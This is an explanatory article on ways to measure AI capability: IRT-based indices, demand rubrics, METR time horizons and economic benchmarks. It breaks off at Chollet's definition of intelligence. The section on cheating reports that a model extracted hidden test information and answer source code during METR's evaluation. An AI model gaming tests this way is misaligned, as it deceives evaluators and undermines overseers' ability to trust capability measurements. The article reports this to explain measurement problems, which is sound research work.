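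If a question has a difficulty of 2 and a discrimination of 1, a test-taker with an ability of 1 is one unit below the difficulty, so her chance of answering correctly is 1/(1 + e), or 27 percent. If her ability rises to 2, her chance rises to 50 percent. The table also shows an easier and a harder question with the same discrimination.

| Difficulty | Chance at ability 1 | Chance at ability 2 | Odds at ability 1 | Odds at ability 2 |
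|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 88% | 2.72 | 7.39 |
| 2 | 27% | 50% | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 5% | 12% | 0.05 | 0.14 |

The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, which equals e^(*a*(*θ* − *b*)). The extra unit of ability raises the chance of success by 15, 23 and 7 percentage points on the three questions, but it multiplies the odds by 2.72 on all of them. When every task has the same discrimination, an extra unit multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task, whatever the test-taker's starting ability.

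If the logistic model fits the results, ability forms an interval scale in Stevens's sense. A move from Competent to Expert, by contrast, does not indicate how much more often a system will succeed.

The zero and the unit are conventions. The predictions stay the same if an analyst adds 100 to every ability and difficulty, which leaves the differences between them unchanged, or doubles them all and halves every discrimination. The equal steps also depend on the choice to measure ability by the logarithm of the odds. With a discrimination of 1, an analyst could replace each ability and difficulty with its exponential, *A* = e^*θ* and *B* = e^*b*, and write the chance of success as *A*/(*A* + *B*). The steps from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 would become steps of 1.7 and 4.7, but the predictions would be identical, so no test result could show which spacing is right.

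### The Epoch Capabilities Index

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, 2025) applies this model to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. It uses 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 scores that a complete table would contain. It estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope (the equivalent of discrimination) by finding the values that most closely reproduce those scores.

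Models that have taken several benchmarks make it possible to compare models that have none in common. Suppose an old model has taken only an easy benchmark, scoring 50 percent, and a new model has taken only a hard one, scoring 60 percent. A third model scores 90 percent on the easy benchmark and 20 percent on the hard one. If both slopes are 1, the third model's ability is ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.2 units, above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 1.4 units below the hard one's, so the hard benchmark is 3.6 units harder. The old model's ability equals the easy benchmark's difficulty, and the new model's ability is 0.4 units above the hard one's, so the new model is 4.0 units more capable than the old one.

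The estimate is sensitive to scores near 0 or 100 percent. If the third model had scored 95 percent on the easy benchmark instead of 90, the gap would have been 4.7 units. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) therefore includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10 and 90 percent, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. The ECI is a continuously updated version of Ho and colleagues' scale and draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

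| Model | Released | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 (fixed) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 161 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

The scores come from different editions of the index. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives those for GPT-4, o1 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the news site ProPakistani reported the one for Claude Fable 5. Epoch scored GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

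The practical effect of the 17-point gap between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra depends on the benchmark. Epoch AI gives WeirdML and ARC-AGI the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A gain of 17 points therefore multiplies the odds of success by about 4 on WeirdML and about 36 on ARC-AGI. Because the slopes differ, which benchmark is harder also depends on the model's ability. A model at 140 should score 39 percent on WeirdML and 25 percent on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59 and 72 percent.

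Unlike a sequence of levels, an interval scale can show whether progress has sped up. Epoch AI finds that the best score began to rise 90 percent faster in April 2024. It also finds that since the first reasoning models appeared that September, the record has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points for models without such training. A sudden change in slope would remain under any smooth re-spacing of the scale, so the finding of an acceleration does not depend on measuring ability in log-odds. The evidence is still imperfect, because Ho and colleagues' detection method found an acceleration 38 percent of the time on average in simulated data with steady progress.

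Equal steps on the index also do not correspond to equal steps on every measure people care about. According to Epoch AI, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched. The time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people. At that rate, a gain of 10 points would quadruple the length of task a model could handle, so each equal step on the index would add more hours than the one before.

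### The cost of assuming one ability

In a one-dimensional model with positive slopes, a system with higher ability must have a higher expected score on every benchmark. The index therefore assumes that systems have a single order, contrary to the objection that systems with different strengths have none. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number cannot fully describe a model's capabilities, and say they chose this form mainly for simplicity.

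The model fits better than one might expect. Its predictions explained, on average, 81 percent of the variance in benchmarks with more than 40 scores and 71 percent in those with more than 25. But Ho and colleagues had fitted the model to these same scores, so the figures show only how well one number summarizes known results.

The prediction errors differ by model family. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Gemini models did the reverse. Ho and colleagues cite another analysis of nearly the same data, which found a second dimension called "Claudiness", meaning strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics. Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software and cybersecurity. It gives the example of a model with a mathematics index of 160 but a general index of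 only 155, and warns that a highly specialized model may get a low general score despite being very capable in its field.

People fit the single scale less well than models do. If a typical adult beats a model at visual puzzles but loses to it at graduate-level science, giving each of them one ability score cannot reproduce both results. The LessWrong post *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* notes that some benchmarks are trivial for humans and hard for AI models. It adds human results to the index and gives every test-taker four ability scores instead of one. This accounts for humans and models finding different tasks hard, but it no longer ranks all test-takers in a single order.

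The ECI scale is anchored to two language models, so a score of 167 does not determine whether a model would count as Competent or Expert. An analyst could add a human tier, but its position would depend heavily on whether the tests were mostly puzzles or mostly science.

### Why the values move

According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a model's score may shift slightly even when it has no new data, because Epoch fits all the models and benchmarks jointly. For example, o1 scores 142.3 in one of Epoch's tables and 142.7 in a later one. The difference is well within the margin of error, as the later table's 90 percent interval is 140.9 to 143.7.

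The choice of benchmarks can matter more. Ho and colleagues say their benchmarks probably lean towards fields such as mathematics and reasoning. They also note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight, much as splitting a task changes the share of tasks a system passes. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of online notes on the organization, Anthropic built its own version of the index from about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Too few results connect the internal benchmarks with the public ones, so Anthropic's scores can't be compared directly with Epoch's.

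Developers can also game the ECI, since tuning a model to several benchmarks will raise its score. Epoch AI reports some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. Epoch runs some tests itself and collects other results from independent leaderboards, which limits selective reporting but does not correct for tuning.

### Rating what each task demands

The ECI infers a benchmark's difficulty from how models score on it, so its values depend on the pool of models. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) instead rate difficulty by examining the question, in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. Their co-author José Hernández-Orallo had earlier proposed the numerical measure of generality.

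Each question is rated on 18 rubrics. Eleven cover cognitive demands such as attention and logical reasoning, five cover kinds of knowledge, and the other two cover how unusual the question is and how much work it takes. Each rubric describes levels from 0 to "5 or more", with three example questions per level. A question about where a girl will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away might be level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. A nineteenth value records how hard the answer is to guess, which is 75 percent for a question with four options.

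OpenAI's GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions, from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, on all the scales. Five people rated a sample and agreed on consensus ratings. GPT-4o's agreement with the consensus averaged 0.86, where 1 would be perfect. The ratings showed that some benchmarks have poor construct validity. For instance, a civil service exam meant to test logical reasoning also made considerable demands on most of the other abilities.

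Zhou and colleagues then ran 15 language models on the questions and estimated each model's 18 abilities separately. To measure knowledge of natural science, they kept only the questions in which no other demand had a higher level. They calculated each model's success rate at each level and fitted a falling logistic curve. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50 percent. For Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, that level was 4.3.

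Llama's ability of 4.3 is less sensitive than an average score to how many questions the test includes at each level. Llama averaged 62 percent on these questions. If a tester included 500 copies of every level 5 question, that average would fall below 40 percent, but the success rate at level 5 and the ability of 4.3 would stay the same. Copying only the level 5 questions that Llama failed, however, would lower the curve. The ability estimate also does not depend on other models' results, so adding new models cannot change it, though changing the rater or the rubrics could.

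Zhou and colleagues describe the results as a ratio scale, on which an ability of 4 is twice an ability of 2. This is a strong claim for levels that a rater assigns from written descriptions. The descriptions establish an order, but equal steps and a meaningful zero require separate evidence.

The profiles still show differences that are lost in a single index. Knowledge increased mostly with a model's size, while training models to reason step by step improved their logic and mathematics. This training also seemed to improve their understanding of other minds, but only about 300 questions tested this.

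### Predicting unseen results

A good measure of ability should help predict how a system will do on tasks it has not yet attempted. A level predicts this poorly because "Competent on most tasks" implies the same forecast for every task. The ECI gives a more precise forecast, but only for the average score on a benchmark whose difficulty is already known, and Epoch can estimate a new benchmark's difficulty only after testing several models on it. A rubric can be used to rate a new question before any model has attempted it.

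Ho and colleagues tested their scale once on results outside the fit. They used about 60 percent of the models in METR's data to relate ability to the logarithm of the time horizon, then predicted the remaining models' horizons. Ability accounted for 85 percent of the variance, compared with 75 percent for scores on GPQA Diamond, a science benchmark. The scale therefore captures something beyond its own benchmarks, although ability and time horizons have both risen over time, which makes a strong correlation easier to obtain.

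Zhou and colleagues tried the harder task of predicting whether a language model would answer each question correctly. For each model, they trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to estimate the chance of a correct answer from the question's 19 values. They compared its forecasts with those of a program that used numerical summaries of the question's words and those of a language model trained to forecast from the full text.

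The table gives the chance that a question the model answered correctly had a higher forecast than one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5, as would forecasting the model's average score for every question. The figures are averages across the 15 models, weighted toward the stronger ones.

| Basis of the forecast | New questions from familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
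| Demand ratings | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| Language model reading the question | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| Summaries of the question's words | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |

The ratings have no advantage on familiar tasks, but they keep more of their predictive value on unfamiliar ones, where a general scale is meant to be useful. The forecast probabilities were close to the actual success rates, with an average error of about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 on new benchmarks. But on new benchmarks the forecasts put about one pair in four in the wrong order. For OpenAI's o1, the most accurate of the 15 models, the share of pairs ordered correctly fell from 0.853 on familiar tasks to 0.710 on new benchmarks.

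These results support the demand ratings more directly than they support the 18 abilities. A random forest can learn any relationship between the ratings and success, and it does not use a model's ability profile. Zhou and colleagues also report that as few as six of the scales predicted success almost as well as all 18. The other scales may still help explain failures, but the forecasts do not show that general intelligence has 18 separate parts.

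*Scales++* (2025) uses the ratings on 16 of the dimensions to choose small subsets of benchmark questions, so that testing a model costs less.

### Failing easy tasks and passing hard ones

An ability estimate gives the task difficulty at which a system succeeds half the time, but not how reliably the system handles easier tasks. For example, two systems can both have an ability of 4 even if one has a steep success curve (a slope of 2) and the other a shallow one (a slope of 0.5).

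| Demand level | Steep curve | Shallow curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 82% |
| 4 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 12% | 38% |

The second system fails almost one in five of the easiest tasks, which could make it unusable for work where errors have serious consequences, yet it passes three times as many of the hardest tasks as the first system. Zhou and colleagues note that language models can solve difficult college mathematics and still struggle with some basic arithmetic. In their data, the curves for attention were steep, while those for knowledge of social science were much flatter. A report of ability should therefore include the slope as well as the 50 percent point.

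Standard item response theory can hide the same problem. If every question has the same discrimination, the ability estimate depends only on how many questions a test-taker gets right. A system that solves only the ten easiest of 20 questions gets the same estimate as one that solves only the ten hardest. Solving only the hardest ten would be extremely unlikely under the model, so checking the model's fit would reveal the problem, but the ability estimate alone would not.

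Models sometimes fail tasks that look easy because the tasks have many parts. If a question contains ten additions and the model must get all of them right, small chances of error add up, as they do when a level requires a pass on many tests. Zhou and colleagues' scale for the amount of work separates this effect from weak arithmetic. They also rate how unusual each question is, which helps identify successes that may come from memory. Neither scale helps when a model fails for a reason that no rubric covers.

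### The top of the scale

Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. In item response theory, a question's information is *a*²*P*(1 − *P*), where *P* is the probability of a correct answer and *a* is the question's discrimination. More information means a more precise estimate of ability. Psychologists plot this quantity to show where on the scale a question measures well, according to a comment on the LessWrong post *A benchmark is a sensor*. With 100 independent questions and a discrimination of 1, the standard error is 0.2 units for a system that answers half of them correctly and 1.0 units for one that answers 99 percent correctly.

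Epoch can respond by adding harder benchmarks while keeping the same scale, because the tests are linked. But the new benchmarks have to be hard enough, and they may not stay hard for long. On the most difficult tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10 percent in early 2026. By June, Claude Fable 5 had reached 88 percent, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

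Very new benchmarks cause the opposite problem. When nearly every model scores close to zero, researchers can tell that the benchmark is hard but not how hard. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks.

The demand scales have no upper limit in principle, but Zhou and colleagues' collection has very few good questions at level 5 or above. Some models have estimated abilities above 5, so their curves cross 50 percent beyond the levels the rubrics distinguish. Where they cross depends partly on the researchers' assumption that every curve reaches zero at level 20, an invented point that they gave half the weight in the fit. They propose a second set of rubrics that would divide the top category into levels 5 to 10 and leave the lower ratings unchanged. Raters would then have to judge the demands of problems they may be unable to solve.

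## Human working time and paid work as units of measurement

Some researchers rate AI systems by how long people need for the tasks the systems can do, or by how much paid work the systems can do well. They use these units because most people know roughly what an hour of work is and what a job pays, whereas a point on the Epoch Capabilities Index means little to anyone who has not studied the index.

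### Ngo's t-AGI

In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2023) calls a system a *t*-AGI if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t* for each task. A one-second AGI would have to beat them at tasks such as recognizing objects in images and judging whether a sentence is grammatical. A one-hour AGI would also have to beat them at tasks such as taking an exam or writing a short article, and a one-month AGI would have to beat them at tasks such as supervising a large project.

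Ngo wanted to replace a single AGI threshold with a continuous spectrum. Because time is continuous, the scale needs no boundaries between levels. But the definition requires a system to beat most experts on most tasks, and both uses of "most" cause the same problem as in the Levels of AGI. A system that beats 60 percent of experts on 60 percent of one-hour tasks qualifies as a one-hour AGI, while one that beats every expert on 45 percent of them does not.

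Human working time also includes only the time spent on the task itself, so it leaves out earlier practice. A chess grandmaster can find a strong move in one second because she has practiced for years.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, turned working time into a measurement. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the time people typically take over tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure, which has three steps:

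1. **Time people on each task.** METR pays professionals with about five years' relevant experience to work as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so successes of one hour and four hours make it a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates or times from quality checks.
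2. **Run the model.** It attempts each task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
3. **Fit a curve.** METR fits a logistic curve, as in item response theory, but with the logarithm of human time in place of an estimated difficulty. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

If *P* is the chance of success on a task that takes people time *t*, and *h* is the horizon, the fitted curve is:

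ln[*P*/(1 − *P*)] = *β* log₂(*h*/*t*)

The slope *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

The horizon measures task length by how long people take, not by how long a model can work alone. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they can complete. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because many people could work on them in parallel.

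The 50 percent success rate at the horizon is also an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who knew which of these groups a task belonged to could predict the result much better than one who knew only the horizon.

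### Results up to late 2026

The horizons in the table below for models up to Claude Opus 4.6 come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports the result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May 2026.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 30 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | 4 minutes | |
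| o1 | 40 minutes | |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The intervals became so wide because METR was running out of hard tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks in its suite take people 16 hours or longer. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, adds in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR more often had to guess how long people take on long tasks. METR calls any measurement above 16 hours on this suite unreliable.

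In November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a new analysis with longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The task suite has changed, so better models may not account for the whole increase from 16 hours to a week.

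The original paper found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, a 3.3-fold increase a year. Faisal gives a recent doubling time of 3.6 months, or about a tenfold increase a year.

### Half the time and four times in five

A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate the evaluator chooses. On METR's older task suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80 percent horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

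These two points determine the curve. Its slope *β* is about 0.41, so each doubling of a task's length cuts the model's odds of success by a third. The other rows below follow from this curve.

| Time the task takes a person | Predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| 7 seconds | 99% |
| 2 minutes | 95% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 16 hours | 33% |

The 99 percent figure is an extrapolation. METR declines to publish horizons at that level because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result a lot. Still, the table shows why Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, considers 50 percent a low bar. On this curve, a company that needs work to be right 95 times in 100 could trust the model only with tasks of up to two minutes.

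METR replies that its 50 and 80 percent horizons have grown at very similar rates, so the choice between them affects estimates of AI's current ability much more than estimates of how fast it is improving.

### The effect of cheating

In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had run in the same harness. On one task, Sol put code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR calculated Sol's time horizon in three ways.

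| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The lowest and highest estimates differ by a factor of 24, or 4.6 doublings. At one doubling every 3.6 months, that is more than 16 months of progress.

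Each rule has a defect. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might have solved the task without cheating. Counting it as a success credits the model for breaking the test. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative about Sol's limits, so the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

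METR did not treat any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It judged that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models, based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend. Some of those scores came from OpenAI, which also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

Developers have no cut-off to aim for here, but they can still compete for the longest horizon. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have fought to beat each other's scores. Such competition creates the conditions for Goodhart's law. METR keeps some of its tasks private and tests open-source models only through providers that agree to retain no data. These precautions protect the tasks from leaking but don't stop a model from attacking the test environment during a test.

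### Twice the hours and twice the ability

Hours form a ratio scale, but a model whose time horizon doubles has not necessarily become twice as capable, because a task that takes humans twice as long may not be twice as hard for an AI system.

METR's method assumes that difficulty for AI systems rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time a task takes people. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption by fitting a flexible curve to results for 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. The curve was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere, so tasks that take people half an hour were hardly more difficult for AI systems than tasks that take two minutes.

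A rise from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both multiply the horizon by ten. If models' ability had improved at a steady rate, their horizons would have risen quickly through the flat stretch and more slowly after it. So a change in the doubling time can come from the tasks as well as the models.

In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus considers it a mistake to measure a problem's difficulty by the hours people need to solve it, though he praises the care that went into METR's problems. One of them, writing software that matches payments across time zones and currencies, takes experts nearly 24 hours. Tasks that take people longer are not always harder for machines. People need several minutes to multiply two ten-digit numbers and less than a second to recognize a friend, yet computers mastered the multiplication decades earlier.

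Fithian's results suggest that the objection is too strong when applied to METR's tasks. Among tasks that took people more than half an hour, the longer ones were also harder for the models, and the relation was regular enough to be useful. But nearly all the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the multiplication example shows how the relation could fail across a wider range of tasks.

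### Beyond software tests

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to data from other fields, including self-driving and computer use. Horizons rose exponentially there too, but their lengths differed between fields. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, so one model could manage a day's work in one field and a minute's work in another. A full description of a system would give its horizon in each field, and combining these into one figure would require weighting the fields.

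Even within software, METR's tasks are tidier than most work. Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* cites differences that METR itself lists: a program can score every task, no task involves other agents, few require using a limited resource sparingly, and few penalize mistakes heavily. Witkin also argues that the people METR timed were too few and too similar to METR's staff to provide a sound baseline.

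Records from AI companies allow a comparison with ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 update, estimates how often coding agents completed its researchers' tasks without help.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents succeeded less than half the time on tasks of a few hours, even though the best models at the time could reportedly finish week-long tasks in METR's tests. The kind of work mattered as much as its length. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

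In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam calculates from such data that agents reach 80 percent success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Based on benchmark trends, he would expect them to reach that rate on tasks 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

The true gap is probably smaller. METR times people who are new to a project, and Naam notes that someone who knows it well may be up to ten times faster. If the companies' estimates assume someone who knows the project well, the same task could count as ten hours at METR and one hour at OpenAI. Correcting for this alone could reduce Naam's gaps to about threefold and fourfold. The companies' figures also depend on which tasks employees choose to give to agents, and employees may give them harder tasks as the agents improve.

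METR's November update supports the view that models lag on untidy work. It included tasks that require judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on coding and mathematics by rewarding answers that pass a program's check, but no program can check whether a research direction was worth choosing.

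### Money in place of hours

METR has also proposed a measure in dollars, the "expenditure horizon", which is the budget at which an AI agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more than the person on a smaller budget and less on a larger one.

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that people spend about 16 hours on each 1 percent gain in speed, mostly on ideas that fail, which costs roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. Six AI models then tried to improve on a record from March 2026, each with a budget of up to $10,000 per run. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5 made no real progress, GPT-5.5 gained about 1 percent, and Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5 percent.

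Unlike a pass-or-fail test, this measure counts partial progress, and it includes the computing cost of experiments. But the result depends on wages and computing prices. If people cost $75 an hour instead of $150, they would produce each gain for half the money, and the agents' horizons would shrink even though their abilities had not changed.

### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." The charter doesn't include a test for this, but two benchmarks from 2025 measure something close to it.

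In September 2025, Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced GDPval. They chose 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to US gross domestic product, and asked experienced professionals to turn their own work into tasks, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals in the same occupation compare a model's work with a human expert's, without knowing which is which, and decide whether the model's is better, as good or worse.

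Mazeika and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released the Remote Labor Index a month later. It consists of projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, including video animation, architectural drawings and small games. Evaluators compare the AI system's files with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects for which they decide the client would.

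| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 1,320 tasks, 220 of them public | 240 projects |
| Average human time | About 7 hours | About 29 hours (median 11.5) |
| What counts as success | Work as good as an expert's, or better | Work that a reasonable client would accept |
| Best system at launch | Claude Opus 4.1, 47.6% | Manus, 2.5% |
| GPT-5 | 38.8% | 1.7% |

GDPval scores rose quickly after that. OpenAI reported 70.9 percent for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83 percent for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. The launch results for the Remote Labor Index predate all 2026 models, so they are a poor guide to what current systems can do.

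Taken alone, GPT-5's GDPval score could suggest that it was approaching the level of a professional, while its automation rate on freelance projects could suggest that it was nearly useless for paid work. One reason for the difference is the size of the assignment. A freelance project has many parts, and one corrupted file or missing scene can make the whole delivery unacceptable. If a project consisted of four GDPval tasks that all had to succeed, and GPT-5 had an independent 38.8 percent chance on each, it would complete the project 2.3 percent of the time, close to its actual automation rate. Real projects don't divide so neatly, but the calculation shows that the two scores need not conflict.

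The kinds of work also differ. GDPval consists largely of documents, spreadsheets and presentations, which suit a language model. Many of the freelance projects require video, sound or three-dimensional design, and a model that writes excellent reports may be unable to open the files they use.

GDPval also gives the model all the information it needs. In most jobs, finding that information is a large part of the work. According to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*, the research firm SemiAnalysis built a newer benchmark, GDPx, to address this. One assignment puts the model in a simulated private equity deal with about 2,000 files to search. When SemiAnalysis released GDPx in November 2026, the best model passed only 12 percent of the assignments, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. Safety filters lowered some models' scores in biology and cybersecurity, so the low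 overall scores partly reflect what developers allow their models to do.

Judging is another source of uncertainty. Human experts agreed with each other on only 71 percent of comparisons in GDPval's public subset. This may be unavoidable, since professionals often disagree about what counts as good work, but a difference of a few points between models could depend on who the judges were.

Even a perfect score on GDPval would not show that a system meets the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter. The benchmark tests separate assignments, while a job also involves deciding what to do next, dealing with colleagues and correcting mistakes weeks later. It also leaves out mainly physical occupations, which the charter's definition does not exclude.

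### What prices leave out

An economic definition leaves out abilities that nobody pays for. Comforting a friend and raising one's own child require much social understanding but are unpaid. If two systems did the same paid work equally well but only one could also do these things, the definition would rate them as equal.

Defining AGI as a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work also makes AGI depend on prices. Suppose an economy consists of $60 billion of writing and $40 billion of nursing, and a system outperforms people only at writing. The system counts as AGI because writing is 60 percent of the economy's value. If cheap AI then cuts the price of writing by 90 percent, the same amount of writing is worth $6 billion, or 13 percent of the new total, and the system no longer counts as AGI even though its abilities haven't changed.

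Law has a similar effect. A simpler tax code could suddenly eliminate most of the market for tax advice, and with it the value of skill in giving it. A rule that only licensed doctors may prescribe drugs matters less, because the charter requires a system to outperform people, not to replace them.

Defenders can reply that an economic measure tracks what users care about. An employer wants to know whether a system can do the accounts, and a high score for working memory is only indirect evidence that it can. Burnell and colleagues partly agree. They regard tests on real work as a complement to their cognitive profile, because such tests can guide deployment decisions and predict economic effects, while the profile can help explain why a system failed.

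Prices also provide weights that no AI developer chose, which partly answers the objection that every weighting of abilities is arbitrary. A benchmark could avoid the problem of falling prices by using wages from before AI systems were common, just as economists often compare output between years at the prices of a fixed base year. The system in the example above would then stay at 60 percent. But the weights would gradually go out of date, and work that did not exist in the base year would have no weight.

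## Learning efficiency: how readily a system acquires new skills

Measures based on working time or pay test systems on jobs that people already know how to do. A developer can improve a system at these jobs by collecting more examples or writing more rules, so a high score may reflect the developer's effort more than the system's intelligence. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 because its engineers had built knowledge of chess into it, but it could not have learned checkers. Some researchers therefore prefer to measure how well a system handles tasks that nobody prepared it for.

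### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg, who later worked on the Levels of AGI, and Marcus Hutter proposed a formal measure of general ability in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). It adds up the rewards that an agent would collect in every environment a computer could simulate:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) *V*(*π*, *μ*)

The sum runs over all computable environments *μ*, which include games, mazes and sequences of numbers to predict. *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward that agent *π* can expect in environment *μ*, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent isn't told the rules and has to discover them by acting and watching what happens. *K*(*μ*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20.

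The result is a single number that can rank any two agents, however different their strengths, because the weights are fixed in advance. Simple environments get more weight, on the basis of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by performance in many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. Even someone who prefers simple hypotheses could think that success in a complicated environment, such as a hospital, matters more than success in a simple one.

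Nobody can calculate universal intelligence exactly, because there are infinitely many environments and no general procedure can find the shortest program for each. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, explain that it is computable only in the limit, which makes it hard to turn into a practical test. Their prototype samples environments at random and averages the agent's rewards.

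The value of *K* also depends on the reference machine, the abstract computer that runs the programs. Switching to another machine changes every *K* by at most a fixed number of bits, but a change of 20 bits multiplies or divides a weight by about a million. If the machine had the rules of chess built in, chess would be one of the simplest environments and would have a large weight. Jan Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that for any computable agent, some reference machine gives it a score arbitrarily close to the maximum. The choice of weights is therefore still arbitrary, because someone has to choose the machine.

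Universal intelligence also does not account for where an agent's ability came from. An agent whose designers hard-coded the solutions to many simple environments would score at least as high as one that worked them out itself.

### Chollet's definition

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. His formula discounts a system's skill by what it already knew and how much it practiced. In simplified form, it is an average over a stated range of tasks:

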